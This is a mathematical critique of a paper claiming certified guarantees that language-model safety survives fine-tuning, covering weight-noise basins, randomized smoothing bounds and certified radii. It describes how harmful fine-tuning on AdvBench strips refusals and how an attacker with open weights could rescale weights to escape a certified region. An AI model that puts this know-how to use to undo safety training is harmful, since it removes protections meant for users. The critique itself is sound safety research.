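H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. The largest is λmax, and their sum is the trace. Under Gaussian noise, the errors on different weights are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and each squared term averages to σ². That leaves

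average rise = (σ²/2) · trace(H)

The worst change of the same length, σ√d, lies entirely along the direction with curvature λmax:

worst rise = (σ²d/2) · λmax

If a network has a million weights, a trace of 200, a λmax of 100 and a noise scale of 0.01, the noise raises the loss by 0.01 on average, while a change of equal length in the worst direction raises it by 5,000. The 5,000 figure only indicates the scale of the problem, because no real loss stays quadratic that far out and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

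It is safer to compare the noise with a step in the worst direction that raises the loss by the same amount. The noise has length 10 and raises the loss by 0.01. A step of length r in the worst direction raises it by ½ · 100 · r², which equals 0.01 when r is about 0.014. That is about a 700th of the length of the noise, and the quadratic approximation is much more believable over such a short distance.

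This calculation makes the model look flatter than it is if training stopped before reaching a minimum, as Chen and colleagues accept it usually does. A remaining slope g adds gᵀε to the change in loss, which averages to zero under noise but reaches ‖g‖σ√d in the worst direction. Some curvatures may also be negative, and these cancel positive ones in the trace. A network whose only nonzero curvatures are 100 and −100 has a trace of zero, so in this approximation noise doesn't increase its average loss.

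The variance of the loss across noisy copies gives some information about how the curvature is distributed, which the average rise does not. In the quadratic case this variance is (σ⁴/2) · trace(H²), where trace(H²) is the sum of the squared curvatures. A few large curvatures increase this sum far more than many small ones with the same total. If no curvature is negative, λmax is at least trace(H²)/trace(H), so a tester who records both the variance and the average rise gets a lower bound on the steepest curvature from the same noisy copies. This works only for a smooth loss. A benchmark score that marks each answer 0 or 1 changes only when an answer flips, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

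### Basin volume

Another way to measure a basin is by how much of weight space it fills. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights land in a region where the network behaves in a given way. If the weights are drawn uniformly, this probability is proportional to the region's volume.

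Suppose that r(u) is the distance from θ to the edge of the basin in direction u, and that every straight line out of θ crosses the edge only once. Then

V = (volume of the unit ball) · E[r(u)^d]

with u a random direction. The exponent d makes this quantity very different from anything that noise measures. With a million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The volume therefore depends almost entirely on the widest directions, which may be far too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample.

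In the quadratic case the basin is an ellipsoid. If its edge is where the loss has risen by c, its half-width along a direction with curvature λ is √(2c/λ), and its volume is proportional to the product of these half-widths. The volume therefore depends on the product of the curvatures, while the average loss increase under noise depends on their sum and the worst-case increase on the largest. Here are two made-up minima, each with a million weights and a trace of 200. In one, all curvatures are equal. The other is the earlier example, with one curvature of 100 and the remaining 100 spread evenly over the other directions.

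| | All curvatures equal | One steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature, λmax | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Average rise in loss under noise with σ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shortest move that raises the loss by 0.01 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Volume, relative to the first column | 1 | about 10¹⁵⁰⁵⁰⁰ |

The two minima have the same average rise. Someone who knows the steep direction can damage the minimum that has it with a move 700 times shorter than the other minimum requires. Yet that minimum also has a much larger volume, because each of its million other directions is slightly wider. "Large basin" can refer to average rise, volume or the length of the shortest damaging move, so a claim that large basins protect a model needs to specify which one. For an attacker who can choose a direction, the relevant row is the shortest damaging move, which neither the noise test nor the volume measures.

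### A search for the worst direction

Chen and colleagues looked for such a direction in real language models. They solved

δ = argmax L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = d

by gradient ascent. They changed δ step by step so as to raise the loss, and after each step they rescaled it to the required length. The constraint gives δ the same length as a typical draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. They then plotted the four benchmarks along the direction they had found, as they had for random directions, for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model.

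Every model lost every ability at the smallest step in the plot, so all the curves overlap and there was no basin. Chen and colleagues compare the result to a cliff.

They compare the worst direction to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. In a space with very many dimensions, some direction is likely to be disastrous even when nearly all are harmless. A search for the worst direction can also miss it, in which case the true worst is at least as bad as the one they found.

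It is unclear how short a move in a chosen direction can destroy the model's abilities, partly because Chen and colleagues give two different lengths for δ. In their formula the length is √d, about 84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights, but in the text beneath it they write that they rescaled δ to length 1. If the first step in the plot was α = 0.0005, as in their table for random directions, the displacement was either 42 or 0.0005. The first reading seems more likely, since they chose the constraint to make the two kinds of plot comparable. A move of 42 in a chosen direction would then destroy all the model's abilities, while random noise of the same length leaves the coding score at 0.89. But in that case the plot doesn't cover moves shorter than 42, and many fine-tuning runs move the weights much less than that.

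Chen and colleagues also use the cliff to explain why ten harmful examples can undo safety training. The cliff can only be part of the explanation, because their search destroyed every ability at once, and an attacker wants a model that still works. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data and followed the direction of that update, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Harmful fine-tuning therefore follows a different direction from the one their search found, one that is steep for safety and nearly flat for everything else.

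### Directions that matter for safety

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's safety depends on the direction in which its weights move. They subtracted the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it, and called the result the alignment direction. To get a harmful direction, they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 10 to 500 harmful examples and took the change in its weights. They then recorded how far they could move the model along each direction before it became unsafe.

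| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The values are relative, so they don't convert into a σ, but the ratios within each row are informative. Yang and colleagues call this shape, long in one direction and thin in another, a "narrow safety basin".

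Their measurement is more convincing than their explanation, which is that moves perpendicular to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones. They found that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to it, with an average cosine of 0.0006 (0 means exactly perpendicular). But their random directions are nearly perpendicular to it too, with a cosine of 0.0085, and random directions were harmless in the experiments of Peng and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so being perpendicular can't be what makes an update harmful.

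Yang and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. In a test on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the method cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead left the share high. If the alignment direction is a single line in weight space, the proposed method penalizes movement in billions of directions rather than just one. That is close to penalizing movement in any direction, which alone might account for much of the benefit.

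Random noise can still be harmless, because it barely moves a model along any one direction or within any small set of directions. Suppose that safety depends on 1,000 perpendicular directions out of 7 billion. Noise with σ = 0.003 has a total length of 251, but its length within those 1,000 directions is only 0.003 × √1000, or about 0.09. A fine-tuning run with a displacement of 1, all of it within those directions, moves the model about ten times as far within them, even though its total displacement is 250 times smaller. The number 1,000 is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any small set of directions. The harmful updates of Yang and colleagues are therefore compatible with the harmless noise of Peng and colleagues.

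### Same function, different σ

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that measures of flatness can rate one set of weights as flat and another as sharp even when both compute exactly the same function. They considered networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights leading out of it by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input. But the outgoing weights are now ten times smaller, so noise of a fixed size is ten times larger relative to them.

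Language models have the same freedom in their attention layers, which determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others. For a pair of words with inputs x and y, the layer computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, and then takes their dot product:

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

If the query weights W_Q are multiplied by 10 and the key weights W_K are divided by 10 (along with any constants added to the queries and keys), the product of queries and keys stays the same, and so does the model's output. Adding noise with σ = 0.003 to the rescaled weights then has the same effect as adding noise of 0.0003 to the original query weights and 0.03 to the original key weights. As the factor grows from 10 to 1,000 or more, the σ-basin eventually almost disappears, even though the model's behaviour without noise has not changed.

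So comparing the σ of two models can mislead, even if the models behave identically. The usual remedy is adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues studied along with the plain version. It gives each weight θᵢ noise with standard deviation ρ|θᵢ|. A weight ten times larger gets ten times the noise, so the rescaling cancels out. Neyshabur and colleagues had already suggested a similar rule, α|θᵢ| + β.

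Another reason to scale the noise, given by Jiang and colleagues, is that uniform noise flips the signs of small weights. With σ = 0.003, a weight of 0.001 changes sign in about 37% of draws, while a weight of 0.02 almost never does. In their experiments, scaling raised the agreement between worst-case sharpness and generalization from 0.40 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.32 for average-case sharpness, the kind that Definition 4.1 uses.

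Rotating queries and keys together doesn't change their dot products, as Chen and colleagues mention, but it can change how much adaptive noise each weight gets. For example, a pair of weights (1, 0) gets noise on the first weight only, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which gets noise on both. The σ-basin is unaffected because uniform Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a rotation. Scaling the noise to the norm of each whole matrix would handle both rotation and rescaling. The layer-by-layer scaling of Peng and colleagues comes close, but it fails under rescaling if the query and key weights count as parts of the same layer, because the enlarged queries would then determine how much noise the shrunken keys receive.

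A more thorough measure would account for symmetries by considering all the equivalent sets of weights together and using, say, the widest basin among them. Neyshabur and colleagues describe a measure of network size, the path norm, that works this way for the rescaling of single units. For a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the search would have to cover many more symmetries.

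Chen and colleagues can also reply that their guarantee doesn't need a σ that is comparable between models. It limits the loss of smoothed score in terms of displacement divided by σ, with both measured on the same set of weights. If someone rescales the weights and measures both again, the inequality still holds, though it may be weaker or stronger.

The dependence of σ on the scale of the weights is less of a defect because fine-tuning depends on that scale too. Adam, a very common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or small. If someone has divided the key weights by 10, the same training run changes them by a larger share of their size. Noise of a fixed size per weight imitates this effect better than adaptive noise does.

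A valid guarantee can still give little protection to a model released with open weights. Models like Llama and Qwen rescale the input of each layer to a standard size before using it. Multiplying all the weights that write into that input by 1,000 therefore leaves the model's answers practically unchanged. Noise with σ = 0.003 in those weights then has a thousandth of the effect, and a given change in behaviour takes a thousand times the displacement there. But an attacker who has downloaded the model can divide those weights by 1,000 again, which moves them far outside any certified radius but does no harm by itself, and then fine-tune the model at its original scale. A provider who runs the fine-tuning on its own machines decides which set of weights to train, so a customer can't use this trick.

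## From tolerance to noise to a bound on lost performance

A benchmark score can jump when a single answer flips, but its average over Gaussian noise in the weights changes only gradually as the weights move. If fine-tuning moves the weights very slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new models form two clouds of points that overlap almost completely, so their average scores must be nearly equal. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues makes this argument precise. It comes from randomized smoothing, a method other researchers developed to protect image classifiers.

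### Randomized smoothing on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned any classifier into one that provably resists the tiny changes that make an image an adversarial example. Their procedure adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy version, and returns the most common class. They call the result the smoothed classifier and the original the base classifier.

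Suppose there are only two classes, and the base classifier picks the right one for a share p of the noisy versions, where p is more than half. Then no change to the image shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of z. Half the curve lies to the left of 0, so Φ(0) = 0.5, and in the same way Φ(1.28) = 0.9 and Φ(2.33) = 0.99. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. A classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy versions therefore resists any change up to 1.28σ, and one that is right on 99% resists any change up to 2.33σ.

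The theorem depends on the base classifier only through p, so it applies to a neural network of any size or design, even if nobody understands how the network works. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same procedure, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest possible.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier labelled 67% of the photographs correctly with σ = 0.25. For 49%, the label was correct and provably stayed the same under any change to the photograph of length up to 0.5. With σ = 1, the same guarantee held for changes of length up to 3 on 12% of the photographs, but overall accuracy fell to 44%.

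The noise is far longer than the changes it protects against. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the certified radii at that noise level were around 1 or 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out small deliberate changes because it is so much larger.

An ordinary classifier performs poorly with that much noise, so they trained theirs on noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues later raised the 49% to 56% in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) by training on noisy images that they had also altered to mislead the smoothed classifier. The formula for the radius stayed the same, and the whole gain came from a higher p.

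### Moving the noise to the weights

The mathematics works for any list of numbers, including the weights of a network. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to weights to protect networks from theft. The owner trains the network to give peculiar labels to a secret set of images, and can then identify a stolen copy because it produces the same labels. A thief can try to erase this watermark by training the network further. Bansal and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the watermark survives as long as the weights move less than a certain distance.

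They used the median accuracy on the secret images over many noisy copies of the network, whereas Chen and colleagues use the average. If the thief moves the weights by a distance r, the new median is at least the old accuracy at percentile Φ(−r/σ). For r = σ, this is the 16th percentile, the accuracy that 84% of the noisy copies reached or exceeded before the move.

For one type of watermark in a small image classifier, with σ = 1, they certified an accuracy of 100% on the secret images for displacements up to 0.6. The certified accuracy fell to 51% at a displacement of 1 and 5% at 1.2. One epoch of fine-tuning with a small step size moved the weights by 2.85, so a thief's fine-tuning would take them outside the certified region in a third to half of an epoch.

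Randomized smoothing over weights was not new when Chen and colleagues applied it to language models, and neither was the idea of using it against further training. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) had already described the watermarking method of Bansal and colleagues as randomized smoothing applied to a model's parameters. Chen and colleagues do not cite Bansal and colleagues, and they call their approach a "conceptual shift" from earlier work, which they describe as dealing with test inputs and training data.

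The new parts are the application to language models' benchmark scores and the finding that large models tolerate noise without special training. Bansal and colleagues had to train their network under noise, which lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. A 7-billion-weight model that keeps a smoothed safety score of 0.9 needs no such training to get the p used in the formula.

### The weak bound

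Write h(θ) for the smoothed score E[S(θ + ε)]. It is an integral over all possible weights w:

h(θ) = ∫ S(w) g(w − θ) dw

where g is the density of the Gaussian noise. Moving θ shifts g and leaves S where it is. The derivative with respect to θ therefore acts only on g, which is smooth, and it doesn't matter that S has jumps. For a direction u of length 1, the calculation gives

slope of h along u = (1/σ) E[z · S(θ + ε)], where z = (u · ε)/σ

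Here z is how far a noisy copy lies from θ in the direction u, in units of σ, and it follows a standard normal distribution. Copies ahead of θ count positively and copies behind it count negatively, so the slope is large when those ahead score much better than those behind. Salman and colleagues use the same identity, Stein's lemma, to attack smoothed classifiers.

How large can the slope be? S lies between 0 and 1, so the expectation is largest if every copy ahead of θ scores 1 and every copy behind it scores 0. In that case

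E[z · S] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

The slope of h therefore never exceeds 1/(σ√(2π)) in any direction. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz, and they call the limit its Lipschitz constant. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, a distance r in a straight line, the slope limit applies all along the line, and

|h(θ′) − h(θ)| ≤ r/(σ√(2π))

This is Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.2. They credit it to Salman and colleagues, but the constant in that group's lemma is twice as large, √(2/π)/σ, which makes its guarantee half as strong. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the smaller constant in the way shown here.

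### The strong bound

The weak bound allows for a case in which half of the noisy copies score 1 and half score 0, giving a smoothed score of 0.5. A smoothed score of 0.9 is only 0.1 below the maximum, so the slope there cannot be as steep.

With the smoothed score fixed at p, the expectation E[z · S] is largest if the copies that score 1 are the ones furthest ahead, which means all copies with z > −Φ⁻¹(p). Integrating as before gives

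slope of h ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The limit is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, the same as in the weak bound, but only 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99.

This limit changes along the way as the smoothed score changes. To deal with that, Salman and colleagues look at Φ⁻¹(h), the position on the bell curve that corresponds to the smoothed score. A small change in h changes this position by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(h)) times as much. Multiplying by the slope limit cancels the factor φ(Φ⁻¹(h)), so the position never changes faster than 1/σ, whatever the score. Over a displacement r it falls by at most r/σ:

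Φ⁻¹(h(θ′)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(h(θ)) − r/σ

Applying Φ to both sides gives Theorem 4.3. With p for the smoothed score before fine-tuning,

h(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

To use it, one finds the position on the bell curve that corresponds to p, moves left by r/σ, and reads off the share at the new position.

A model with a σ-basin has a smoothed score p of at least S(θ) − τ, so we can use S(θ) − τ in place of p. For example, a perfectly safe model with a tolerance τ of 0.1 has p ≥ 0.9.

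Chen and colleagues state the underlying lemma for all real-valued functions, but it applies only to functions with values between 0 and 1, because Φ⁻¹ is undefined outside that range. Benchmark scores lie within it, so the restriction doesn't matter here.

A more serious mistake is their claim that the strong bound removes the conflict between learning and forgetting. They argue that the Lipschitz constant is small for high scores and large for low ones, so a model can gain more on a new task than it loses on an old one. But the slope limit is largest at a score of 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Suppose a model has a smoothed score of 0.9 on an old task and 0.05 on a new one, with σ = 0.003. At a displacement of 0.001, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.07 on the old task and a gain of at most 0.04 on the new one. Even where the permitted gain is larger than the permitted loss, the theorem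 does not guarantee any gain.

The same argument shows that h(θ′) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), so the bound limits learning as strictly as forgetting. A displacement small enough to guarantee that an ability with a smoothed score of 0.9 won't fall below 0.5 also guarantees that one with a score of 0.1 won't rise above 0.5.

### A worked example

The values below for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B are calculated from the two formulas with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. They were not measured on a fine-tuned model.

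| Displacement r | r/σ | Strong bound | Weak bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.00384 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.005 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.02 | below 0, no information |

The certified radius is the largest displacement at which the bound keeps the smoothed score above a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.5 it is about 0.0038. This threshold comes from image classification, where more than half of the votes is enough for the right answer. For an average over harmful requests it is very lenient, because a score of 0.5 means that half of the answers are unsafe. For a threshold t, the radius is

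R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t))

and keeping the smoothed safety score above 0.8 allows a displacement of only 0.0013.

The radius of 0.0038 is tiny next to the noise's total length of 251 because only the noise's spread along the line from θ to θ′ affects how much the two clouds of noisy copies overlap. Along any one line, the noise is typically only about 0.003.

For the same reason, neither bound includes the number of weights. A larger model has a larger certified radius only if it tolerates noise with a larger σ. Chen and colleagues found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. If σ doubled and p stayed at 0.9, the radius would rise from 0.0038 to about 0.0077.

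They also point out that the radius grows in proportion to σ if p stays the same. But for a given model, p falls as the tester adds more noise. The coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B show this effect, if we treat each reported score as the smoothed score at that noise scale. The radii are again calculated from the scores, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Noise scale σ | Coding score | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
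| 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.0022 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.0026 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | none |

Doubling the noise from 0.002 to 0.004 adds less than a fifth to the radius, and a little more noise removes the guarantee altogether.

### How sampling limits the radius

In theory, the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. But even if all n samples are safe, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p is only a^(1/n), where a is the permitted chance of error.

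Cohen and colleagues put this limit into their formula and get a ceiling on the radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(a^(1/n))

Chen and colleagues used a 99% interval with the error split equally between its two ends, so a is 0.005. If all 100,000 of their samples were safe, the lower limit for p would be about 0.99995, and the ceiling would be about 3.9σ, or 0.012 at σ = 0.003.

More samples increase the certified radius very little, because the tail of the bell curve thins out fast. By the same arithmetic, certifying a radius of 5σ (0.015) takes about 18 million samples without a failure, and 6σ (0.018) takes more than 5 billion. Certifying a displacement of 1, which is 333σ, would take a number of samples with about 24,000 digits.

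Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region at σ = 0.003. With p = 0.9, the strong bound at that distance is only 0.02, as the first table shows. A bound of 0.5 would require p = 0.9996. A run of 100,000 samples could establish a value that high, but they report only 0.9 for the safety score.

Using less noise doesn't avoid the ceiling either. The reported safety score for Qwen2.5-7B is 1 at σ = 0.001. Even if all 100,000 samples were safe at this noise level, the certified radius would be about 0.0039, practically the same as with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9.

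### Why a better proof would not help

The strong bound is exact for one simple score, so no sharper theorem can hold for every score. In this example, a flat boundary divides weight space, and every model on one side is perfectly safe, with S = 1, while every model on the other is completely unsafe, with S = 0. The original model is on the safe side, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary.

Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy stays on the safe side with probability Φ(σΦ⁻¹(p)/σ), which is p. Now an attacker moves the weights by r straight towards the boundary. The remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, so the smoothed score becomes

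Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which is precisely the strong bound. For σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the boundary is 0.0038 away. A model like this passes the same noise test as Qwen2.5-7B and becomes completely unsafe after a move of 0.0039 in the wrong direction. A theorem that uses only σ and p has to allow for it.

A real language model need not have such a boundary nearby, but proving a larger radius requires knowing something more about the model. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) works out one case, in which the outputs cannot exceed some maximum below 1. If no set of weights could score above 0.95, for example, the steepest possible slope at p = 0.9 would be about 42% lower. A safety score has no such maximum, since the original model may already score 1.

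*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* considers a function whose rate of change has a known limit before smoothing. This limit rules out a sudden drop from 1 to 0 and gives the smoothed function a smaller Lipschitz constant. A benchmark with 0-1 marks doesn't qualify, because its score can drop suddenly. The probability of refusing a request might qualify, but someone would have to prove a useful limit on how fast it changes with the weights.

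Testing each prompt separately can also give a stronger bound. Suppose the smoothed safety score is 0.9 because, under any noise, the model is always unsafe on a tenth of the prompts and always safe on the rest. The bound for the average falls to 0.5 at a displacement of 0.0038, but averaging separate bounds for each prompt would still give 0.9. The average of the separate bounds is never worse than the bound for the average, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) is a convex function of p (its graph curves upwards). However, taking 100,000 samples for each of the 520 prompts in AdvBench would mean generating 52 million answers.

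### The model without noise

Everything so far concerns the smoothed score. But people normally run a fine-tuned model without noise, and the theorem does not limit how unsafe the model can be in that case.

Suppose that S is 0 for all weights within a distance of 1 from the new weights θ′ and 1 everywhere else. The new model is then unsafe on every prompt. But if it has 7 billion weights and the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.003, nearly all its noisy copies lie at a distance of about 251 from θ′, so its smoothed score is practically 1. This would still be true if the unsafe region had a radius of 200, because the chance that the noise is shorter than 200 is less than one in 10 to the power of 100 million.

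The watermarks of Bansal and colleagues behaved similarly. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning with the small step size, one network's accuracy on the secret images was 9.4% without noise, about chance for ten classes. With noise, its median accuracy was still 100%. The weights had moved well beyond the certified radius by then, so the theorem no longer guaranteed the smoothed accuracy. Still, this case shows that fine-tuning can remove a behaviour from the plain network while its noisy copies keep it.

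This is acceptable for a watermark, because an owner who gets hold of the suspect weights can add the noise and check the median. With safety training, the person running the model decides whether to add noise, and an attacker with open weights has no reason to.

A provider of hosted fine-tuning could answer each request with a noisy copy of the model instead of the model itself, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The smoothed score would then be the chance of a safe answer to a randomly chosen benchmark prompt, and the theorem would apply. The provider would have to draw the noise after the fine-tuning and independently of it. If the provider fixed the noise once and then let customers train the noisy model, the result would be an ordinary model with slightly different weights and no guarantee. The noise would also make the model slightly worse for users, particularly at coding.

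### One noisy copy at a time

Chen and colleagues expect that in practice a provider would use a single noisy copy. To show that one copy is unlikely to be much worse than the average, they cite a theorem about the concentration of Gaussian variables. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S(θ + ε) ≥ E[S(θ + ε)] − 𝓛σ√(2 log(1/δ))

where 𝓛 is the Lipschitz constant of S. This is the score before smoothing, and a 0-1 score has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it is the same everywhere. When one answer in a benchmark of 520 flips, S changes by 1/520 over a distance of zero. The right side is then minus infinity, and the theorem is true but useless.

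The constant of the smoothed score, 1/(σ√(2π)), is finite, but inserting it would make the theorem describe a different function. It also wouldn't help, because with δ = 0.05 the term to subtract would be 0.98, which is more than the whole smoothed score of 0.9.

In the flat-boundary example, a single noisy copy can be completely unsafe. At a displacement of 0.001, the smoothed score is 0.83, but 17% of the noisy copies are unsafe on every prompt and the rest are perfectly safe.

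The percentile method of Bansal and colleagues bounds the share of noisy copies that reach a given safety score, which the concentration theorem cannot do. Each noisy copy gets a mark of 1 if its safety score is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. This mark lies between 0 and 1, so the strong bound applies to its average, which is the share of copies that reach 0.95. If 99% of the noisy copies reach 0.95 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning displaces the weights by 0.001 with σ = 0.003, the share afterwards is at least Φ(2.33 − 0.33), or about 98%. Each sample takes far more compute, because the tester has to run the whole benchmark on each copy.

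Drawing new noise for each answer spreads the risk over all users, but it gives a persistent user more chances to get an unsafe answer. If a noisy copy refuses a particular request with probability 0.83, someone who asks ten times has about an 85% chance of getting at least one. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by taking a vote among many noisy versions, typically 100 for a quick prediction. A provider could likewise have 100 noisy copies vote on whether to refuse, and at 0.83 the vote would almost certainly favor refusal. Each request would need about a hundred times as much computation.

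## What the bound covers when an attacker changes the weights

For Qwen2.5-7B the certified radius is a few thousandths, so the guarantee is useful only if training moves the weights by about that much. Chen and colleagues measured the displacement for several pairs of models. The last column of this table uses the strong bound to calculate the noise scale at which a smoothed score of 0.9 for the original model would make the certified radius reach the new weights. With a threshold of 0.5, that noise scale is the displacement divided by 1.28.

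| Change | Displacement | Noise scale needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful fine-tuning on AdvBench, step size 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, step size 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, step size 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its own base model | 25.98 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to the official long-context version | 152.06 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled model | 358.99 | 280 |

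Chen and colleagues give the guaranteed region a radius of 0.01 in every case, and all of these weight changes fall outside it. The shortest is about seven times that radius, and about 18 times the radius of 0.0038 that a smoothed score of 0.9 supports. At a displacement of 0.071, the strong bound guarantees a smoothed safety score of at least about 10⁻¹¹¹.

A displacement of 0.01 is small even compared with rounding error. Developers often publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Changing about 6,700 of the 7 billion weights by one step each produces a displacement of 0.01. If a typical weight is about 0.02, rounding a model to bfloat16 from a more precise format displaces its weights by roughly 3, about as far as the longer Alpaca run did.

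Chen and colleagues answer that the guaranteed region is only a lower limit. Outside it, a model is certain to degrade only if its weights move in the worst direction, and normal fine-tuning does not move them that way. This is a fair point about users who train on ordinary data, but an attacker chooses the direction, so a guarantee against attackers has to hold for the directions they would choose.

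### An unsafe model close to the original

The harmful run that moved the weights by 0.071 matters most because it ends close to the original model. Noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of 251, about 3,500 times that distance. If this run removed the model's safety, a model can be unsafe even when its distance from the original is far smaller than the noise length.

It probably did, because the model quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is" in the 10-step harmful run that Chen and colleagues describe, and the run in the table uses the same data. They don't say outright that the two runs are the same, and they give no safety score at a displacement of 0.071. Their plot doesn't settle the matter. They scaled the update direction to the length of Gaussian noise, so the first step in the plot is probably at a displacement of about 42, as in their plot of the worst direction.

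There are also reasons for doubt. Ten steps at a step size of 10⁻⁶ is a far weaker attack than that of Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned an undefended Llama-2-7b on harmful examples for 250 steps with a step size 20 times larger. In one version of their test, the harmfulness score, a classifier's average rating in per cent, rose only from 5.0 to 27.1. However, Qwen may be easier to break than Llama, and an opening such as "Sure, here is" is easy to learn. The displacement also looks a little too small. Adam moves each weight by about the step size in its first step, which for 7 billion weights and a step size of 10⁻⁶ gives a displacement of 0.084, more than that of the whole ten-step run. Rounding or a gradual warm-up of the step size could explain the shortfall. Running AdvBench on the fine-tuned model would answer the question.

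The base model supports the same point without relying on that run. Chen and colleagues use the name Qwen2.5-7B for the version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, and the base model is the version without this training. The training moved the weights by a distance of 26, about a tenth of the noise length, and that change accounts for everything it added, including refusals. Base models cannot hold a conversation and so cannot be scored on the benchmarks, which is why Chen and colleagues leave them out of their experiments. Yet by the measure in their table, the base model lies well within the basin of the instruction-tuned one.

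A model can also work well outside that distance. Chen and colleagues write in their caption that fine-tuning always stays within the basin, whose size they give as 250.99. But the distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of a larger model, works even though it is 359 away from its starting point. For the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, random noise of that length would have a σ of about 0.0043 and would lower the coding score from 0.88 to somewhere between 0.54 and 0.74.

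We can infer little about a model's safety or competence from whether its weights lie within a distance of 251 of the original weights, because 251 is the length of a typical random change and training does not change weights at random.

### How much noise would be enough?

For the bound to cover the harmful run, Qwen2.5-7B would have to keep a smoothed safety score of 0.9 at σ = 0.055. Its coding score fell to 0.11 at a tenth of that noise level. Noise with σ = 0.055 has a length of about 4,600, two and a half times the distance between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues measured that distance as 1,821 and describe it as the distance between two distinct pre-trained models.

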